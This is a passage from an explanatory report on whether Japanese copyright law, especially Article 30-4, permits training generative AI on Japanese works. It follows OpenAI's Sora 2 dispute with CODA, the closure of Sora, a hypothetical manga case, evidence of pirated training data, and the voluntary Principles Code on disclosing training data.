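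ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025), a website that follows AI copyright disputes, read the post as a switch from opt-out to opt-in. But Altman wrote only that the new controls would be "similar to" the opt-in rule Sora applied to people's likenesses, which left room for the doubts Japanese publishers expressed at the end of the month.

Altman's post doesn't mention training, and even a strict opt-in for characters would not have given anyone a say over it. OpenAI could stop Sora 2 from drawing a character by blocking certain prompts or checking finished videos, but the model would still have learned from whatever pictures it had trained on. The promised revenue also depended on users generating a character, so an illustrator whose drawings helped train the model would get nothing if users didn't ask for any of the illustrator's characters.

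OpenAI responded publicly to CODA in early November 2025, in a statement quoted by Fortune (2025). It said it was "engaging directly with studios and rightsholders" and learning from how people used Sora 2, including in Japan. It also said that many anime fans wanted to interact with their favourite characters, and that it had set up guardrails to stop the app from generating well-known characters without their owners' consent. This partly meets CODA's request for a sincere response to complaints about outputs. The quoted statement does not address CODA's other request, that OpenAI stop training on members' works without permission. That omission is neither an admission nor a claim that the training was lawful.

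The guardrails are hard to assess from outside. CODA told the panel that the results of its Doraemon tests had varied greatly over time, but it did not name the system it had tested.

### The end of Sora

On 24 March 2026, less than six months after launching Sora 2, OpenAI announced that it was closing Sora, before anyone could properly test its promises. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026) describes the decision as part of an effort to simplify the company's products. Demand had also weakened, with downloads down 45% by January, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026).

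The closure also ended OpenAI's most prominent attempt to license characters. Disney had agreed to let Sora users generate more than 200 of its characters and to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. In OpenAI's press release, Altman presented the deal as an example of AI companies and creative leaders working together responsibly. Bloomberg reported that the deal consisted entirely of stock warrants, with no cash licence fee, and a source told Axios that no money ever changed hands. The agreement shows that a company controlling many famous characters could negotiate terms for their use in videos, but not what a Japanese illustrator could get or what anyone could charge for training.

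There is no public sign that OpenAI paid Japanese rights holders under the revenue-sharing trial. Altman had said the company would work out its approach in Sora and then apply it across its products. OpenAI does not appear to have announced a version for Japan since.

OpenAI told CODA on 27 March that it would end Sora 2, both as an app and as a service for other developers. In *Receipt of Report from OpenAI Regarding the Termination of the “Sora2” Service* (2026), CODA called the decision a milestone in its efforts but did not claim to have caused it. CODA said it had kept sending OpenAI information about infringement since its October letter, and announced a wider investigation of generative AI services for the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry. The app closed on 26 April, and OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gave 24 September as the closing date for the developer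 service.

OpenAI's Japanese office does not appear to have made any later public statement about Article 30-4 or to have published comments on the draft Principles Code. The company may have commented privately, since the Cabinet Office's summary of the consultation does not name who commented. BSA, which still listed OpenAI as a member in August 2026, did comment, but a trade body's submission does not prove that every member agrees with all of it.

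## Where the two sides part: governing law, outputs, pirated copies and disclosure

Article 30-4 decides whether OpenAI may train on Japanese works only if Japanese law governs the copying. Much of that copying may have happened in the United States, yet both sides argue as if Article 30-4 settles the question. Even under Japanese law, the answer depends on facts about OpenAI's data and intentions that outsiders mostly can't see.

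In a hypothetical case, a Tokyo publisher owns *Harbour Nine*, a manga series about a heron that pilots a ferry. The publisher posts sample chapters on its website, and pirates have posted the rest elsewhere. An American developer copies all the chapters, trains a video model on them and releases an app. A user in Osaka then uses the app to make a clip of the heron steering its ferry through a storm.

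### Which country's law governs the training

When copying crosses borders, a court must first decide which country's copyright law applies. The General Understanding treats damages separately from injunctions, which are orders to stop the infringement. The law of the place where the infringement's result occurred normally applies to damages. For injunctions, the General Understanding relies on a reading of the Berne Convention, the main copyright treaty, under which Japanese law applies if the act of use took place in Japan. The law that governs the claim also determines which exceptions the developer can use.

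The subcommittee listed three circumstances that make Japanese law more likely to apply:

- the program that collects the training data runs on a server in Japan and copies works in the process;
- the finished model runs on a server in Japan and generates output that includes existing works;
- an online service sends such output to users in Japan.

Only the first of these concerns training. The Osaka user's clip meets the third wherever the servers are, so the publisher of *Harbour Nine* could probably sue over the clip under Japanese law. But if the developer collected the chapters and trained the model on American servers, that copying meets none of them. The developer's terms of use don't change this, because a choice-of-law clause binds only the parties to the contract, and the publisher isn't one.

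The publisher could still make two arguments, though both look difficult. The first is that it lost money in Japan, so the result of the copying occurred there. The subcommittee did not say where the result of copying on a foreign server occurs and left such cases to the courts. The second argument is that the model itself is a copy of the manga. If a court agreed, installing the model on a Japanese server might be an act of copying in Japan.

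Little is publicly known about where OpenAI copies works and trains its models. The Associated Press reported in *Artificial intelligence technology behind ChatGPT was built in Iowa* (2023) that OpenAI had developed GPT-4 in Microsoft's data centres in Iowa. This suggests that American law governs the training of at least one important model, but it doesn't show where the programs that collected the data ran. OpenAI does not appear to have said where it trained Sora 2.

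If OpenAI copied its training data in the United States, narrowing Article 30-4 would have little effect on that copying. The change would mainly affect companies that copy works in Japan, including the Japanese start-ups that already complain about the cost of disclosure. Article 30-4 would matter much more to OpenAI if the company began collecting data or training models in Japan.

For copying in the United States, the main question is fair use, which American courts have not settled for generative AI. According to XenoSpectrum's *AIに記事を学習されても使用料は支払われない？* (Kobayashi, 2026), the US Justice Department filed a 20-page statement on 1 September 2026 in the combined lawsuits against OpenAI and Microsoft in New York. The department divided the development of a language model into acquiring works, training on them and producing output, and argued that copying for training is fair use. It also rejected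 the "market dilution" theory discussed in a case against Meta, which holds that training may not be fair use because large amounts of AI output reduce demand for the originals. Most of the Japanese subcommittee similarly rejected the idea that imitations of a style could trigger the proviso.

The Justice Department's view does not bind the court, and the lawsuits were still pending in November, as Authors Alliance noted in *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2026). In another case, a US appeals court ruled on 29 September that ROSS Intelligence's copying of Westlaw case summaries to train a rival legal search tool was not fair use. The court distinguished that tool from generative AI, according to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026), so the ruling does not decide OpenAI's case.

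Records showing where OpenAI's crawlers, storage and training computers were located would settle most of the factual question. A Japanese court would still have to decide where the result of foreign copying occurs.

### Whether Sora 2's clips reveal an enjoyment purpose

Assuming Japanese law governs the training, the exception would not cover the copying of *Harbour Nine* if the developer did it partly so that people could enjoy the manga's creative expression. The General Understanding makes the developer's purpose at the time of copying decisive, so a clip that appears months later is only indirect evidence. Overlaps that occur "remarkably frequently" may suggest an enjoyment purpose, but not if users were trying to get them.

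That last condition is a serious problem for rights holders, because many people used Sora 2 to make clips of famous characters. A count of all the Pokémon videos in the app would mix those requests with any copying the model did unprompted. A better test would use prompts that neither name nor describe the character. If a user asks for "a bird on a boat" and the *Harbour Nine* heron keeps appearing, in its own cap and on its own ferry, the user's intentions can't explain it. Nobody appears to have published such a test of Sora 2, and OpenAI has since closed the service, so a court would now need saved prompts and videos.

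Some subcommittee members thought that effective measures against infringing output suggest a developer had no enjoyment purpose when it copied the works. OpenAI could point to its guardrails, but Altman promised finer controls over characters only after Sora 2's launch. Measures that a company adds after complaints are weak evidence of its purpose when it collected the training data.

The lack of strict controls at launch doesn't prove an enjoyment purpose either. OpenAI's initial opt-out policy is some evidence about the product it wanted to sell and helps the rights holders a little. But a company can tolerate such clips without having copied the works in order to produce them. Internal messages showing that OpenAI chose anime so that the model could reproduce its characters would be far stronger evidence. Based on public information, the clips probably don't establish an enjoyment purpose.

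Filters matter more directly in a claim about the clip itself. If *Harbour Nine* was not in the training data and the user didn't know the manga, the subcommittee would treat the resemblance as coincidence, and there would be no infringement. If the manga was in the training data, a reliable filter could still rebut the presumption that the clip depends on it. Some members disagreed because they thought a model that had learned from a work still depended on it, so a filter could at most show that the user was not negligent.

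The user in Osaka makes the clip, but the company may also be responsible. Tosaki, Tajima and Komiya (2025) explain in *Trade Marks & Copyright 2025* that this is more likely if the system produces infringing output very frequently, or if the company knows such output is a strong possibility and does nothing to prevent it. OpenAI's guardrails therefore give it some protection, though how much depends on how well they worked.

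If the publisher won against the company over the clip, it could ask a court to order the company to block certain prompts or prevent similar output. It could also have *Harbour Nine* removed from the dataset if the company was likely to train on it again. The subcommittee did not expect courts to order a company to remove a work's influence from an existing model, because that could mean retraining the model at about the original cost.

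No Japanese court appears to have ruled on whether Article 30-4 covers training generative AI. The newspapers' pending cases against Perplexity concern a service that retrieves and summarises articles, so even a judgment against the company might not settle the question for a general model like OpenAI's.

### Whether pirated copies matter

The developer in the example took the later chapters of *Harbour Nine* from a pirate site. Under Article 30-4, this does not automatically make the training unlawful. The subcommittee reasoned that often only the copyright owner can tell whether a copy infringes, and that infringing copies range from whole manga series on pirate sites to a social media post that quotes slightly too much.

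The subcommittee nevertheless said that developers should strictly refrain from collecting data from sites they know to be hosting pirated works. But doing so adds to their risk of liability for what the model produces, which gives the publisher a stronger case over the heron clip than over the training.

Some members also thought the proviso is more likely to apply to training if the developer knew, or should have known, that a copy was pirated. A related suggestion was that a developer should face a greater risk of liability if it learns of the piracy, for example through a notice from the owner, and then does nothing to keep the work's expression out of its output. The publisher of *Harbour Nine* would therefore benefit from sending developers a list of the pirate sites that carry its manga, because they would then find it much harder to claim that they did not know.

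The evidence about OpenAI comes from the American litigation. *「OpenAIもLibGenなど海賊版をダウンロードしてAI学習していたことが法廷で明らかに」「若者のマンガ離れ論ふたたび」など、週刊出版ニュースまとめ＆コラム #731* (鷹野, September 2026) reported that court proceedings had revealed that OpenAI downloaded pirated copies from LibGen and elsewhere and trained AI on them. LibGen (Library Genesis) is a large online collection of pirated books and papers.

Ars Technica reported in *OpenAI desperate to avoid explaining why it deleted pirated book datasets* (2025) that a judge had ordered OpenAI to hand over internal communications about two datasets that drew heavily on LibGen. OpenAI had deleted the datasets before it released ChatGPT in 2022, and said it had stopped using them.

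This is much better evidence about OpenAI's sources than the Sora 2 clips are. It undermines any suggestion that pirated books entered the training data only by accident during a general web crawl. But it concerns books used for language models, and the reports don't establish that these included Japanese manga or that OpenAI used pirated video for Sora 2.

Pirated sources may matter more in the United States than in Japan. Kobayashi points out that the Justice Department's statement does not address whether developers acquired their copies lawfully, the issue behind Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors. An American court could therefore accept that training is fair use and still hold OpenAI liable for downloading pirated books. Under Article 30-4, the download is part of the copying for data analysis, and the exception usually covers it.

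To use the LibGen evidence in a Japanese case, rights holders would need lists showing which files OpenAI downloaded and when, and would have to find their own titles on them. They would also need to show what OpenAI's staff knew about the source. This evidence would not resolve the disagreement over the proviso, which only a court or the Diet can settle.

### What a rights holder can find out

The publisher of *Harbour Nine* can't easily prove any of this without knowing what the developer copied. The Japanese government published the Principles Code on 25 August 2026 to address this problem.

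Under the Cabinet Office's *Principles-Code for Protection of Intellectual Property Protection and Transparency*, companies that accept the code either follow each principle or explain publicly why they don't. The government borrowed this "comply or explain" method from codes for institutional investors. The code is voluntary, and its scope includes foreign companies whose generative AI is available in Japan, such as OpenAI.

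Under Principle 1, a company should publish a summary of how it builds its models and protects intellectual property. The summary should describe the training process, the types of data used and whether the data came from crawling, public datasets or third parties. It should also name the company's crawlers and state when they collected data. The company should also report whether it obeys robots.txt, keeps training logs, tries to avoid pirate sites and takes steps against infringing output. Such a summary could show that a model was trained on "publicly available web data", but it probably wouldn't show that the data included a specific work such as *Harbour Nine*.

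Principle 2 is more useful to the publisher. Under it, a rights holder who is in a legal dispute or preparing for one may ask whether the training data includes a particular web address or similar item. The rights holder must give specific grounds, state what the answer is for, and promise not to use the answer for anything else. The company needs to check only information it can easily access.

The publisher can easily supply the web addresses of its sample chapters. To ask about the pirated chapters, it would have to know which site the developer used, and there may be no web address if the developer got them in a bulk download. Under Principle 3, the Osaka user could make a similar inquiry by supplying the clip and the prompt after noticing that the clip resembled an existing manga.

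None of the principles requires a company to reveal trade secrets or sensitive information about safety and security. In August, BSA welcomed that limit and the code's non-binding status. The exemption is reasonable for a model's design, but a company could stretch it to cover almost any question about training data. The Cabinet Office will not prevent this. According to its filing form, the office confirms that a company is in business and has published its statement, but does not review the statement's content or answer questions from third parties.

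The Cabinet Office began accepting filings on 26 October 2026. *生成AIの知財コード、届け出初日は5社 Googleは学習データの個別照会を実施せず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that five businesses filed that day: ABEJA, Google, Truth-Science, By My Side Labs and SB Intuitions. OpenAI was not on the official list as updated on 27 October. Companies can file later, so its absence does not mean it refused to file, but there was no OpenAI filing to show how it would answer a question about a particular work.

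Google published the summary that Principle 1 asks for but declined to answer questions about individual addresses. It gave three reasons:

- its models are not databases and do not store the original data or web addresses;
- it has no system that can reliably tell outsiders whether it used a particular address for training;
- answering could expose trade secrets or sensitive safety information.

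The first reason doesn't address Principle 2, which is about the training data, not what the finished model stores. The second is stronger, since checking billions of addresses accurately may be difficult. But under the code, a company that hasn't yet built a system for answering should say when it expects to have one, and 春夏冬 notes that Google gave no date. The third is hard to assess from outside. A yes or no about one manga chapter would reveal very little, though thousands of such answers might reveal how Google selects its data.

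ABEJA also declined, saying that it does not hold the source addresses of its training data. SB Intuitions, which develops the Sarashina3 models, agreed to answer both rights holders and users as far as it considers reasonable given its records. Its offer shows that at least one developer can answer such questions, although it is not yet clear how much its answers will reveal.

The public was sceptical from the start because the code is not binding, according to *Japan adopts new guidelines urging AI companies to disclose training data* (Amber V, 2026). In the Cabinet Office's summary of comments on the draft, some people wanted the code to be compulsory, and others wanted the government to start considering legislation if enough companies ignored it. The digital minister, Furukawa, said on 23 October that the government would watch the filings and update the code as needed.

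So far, American litigation has revealed more about OpenAI's training data than the Principles Code has. A judge can order a company to hand over internal records, and the company can't publish an explanation instead. A Japanese disclosure law could narrow that gap without changing Article 30-4. The code draws on the spirit of Japan's AI law, but the reported plans for revising that law, outlined on 27 November, do not appear to include changes to copyright or a duty to answer rights holders' questions.
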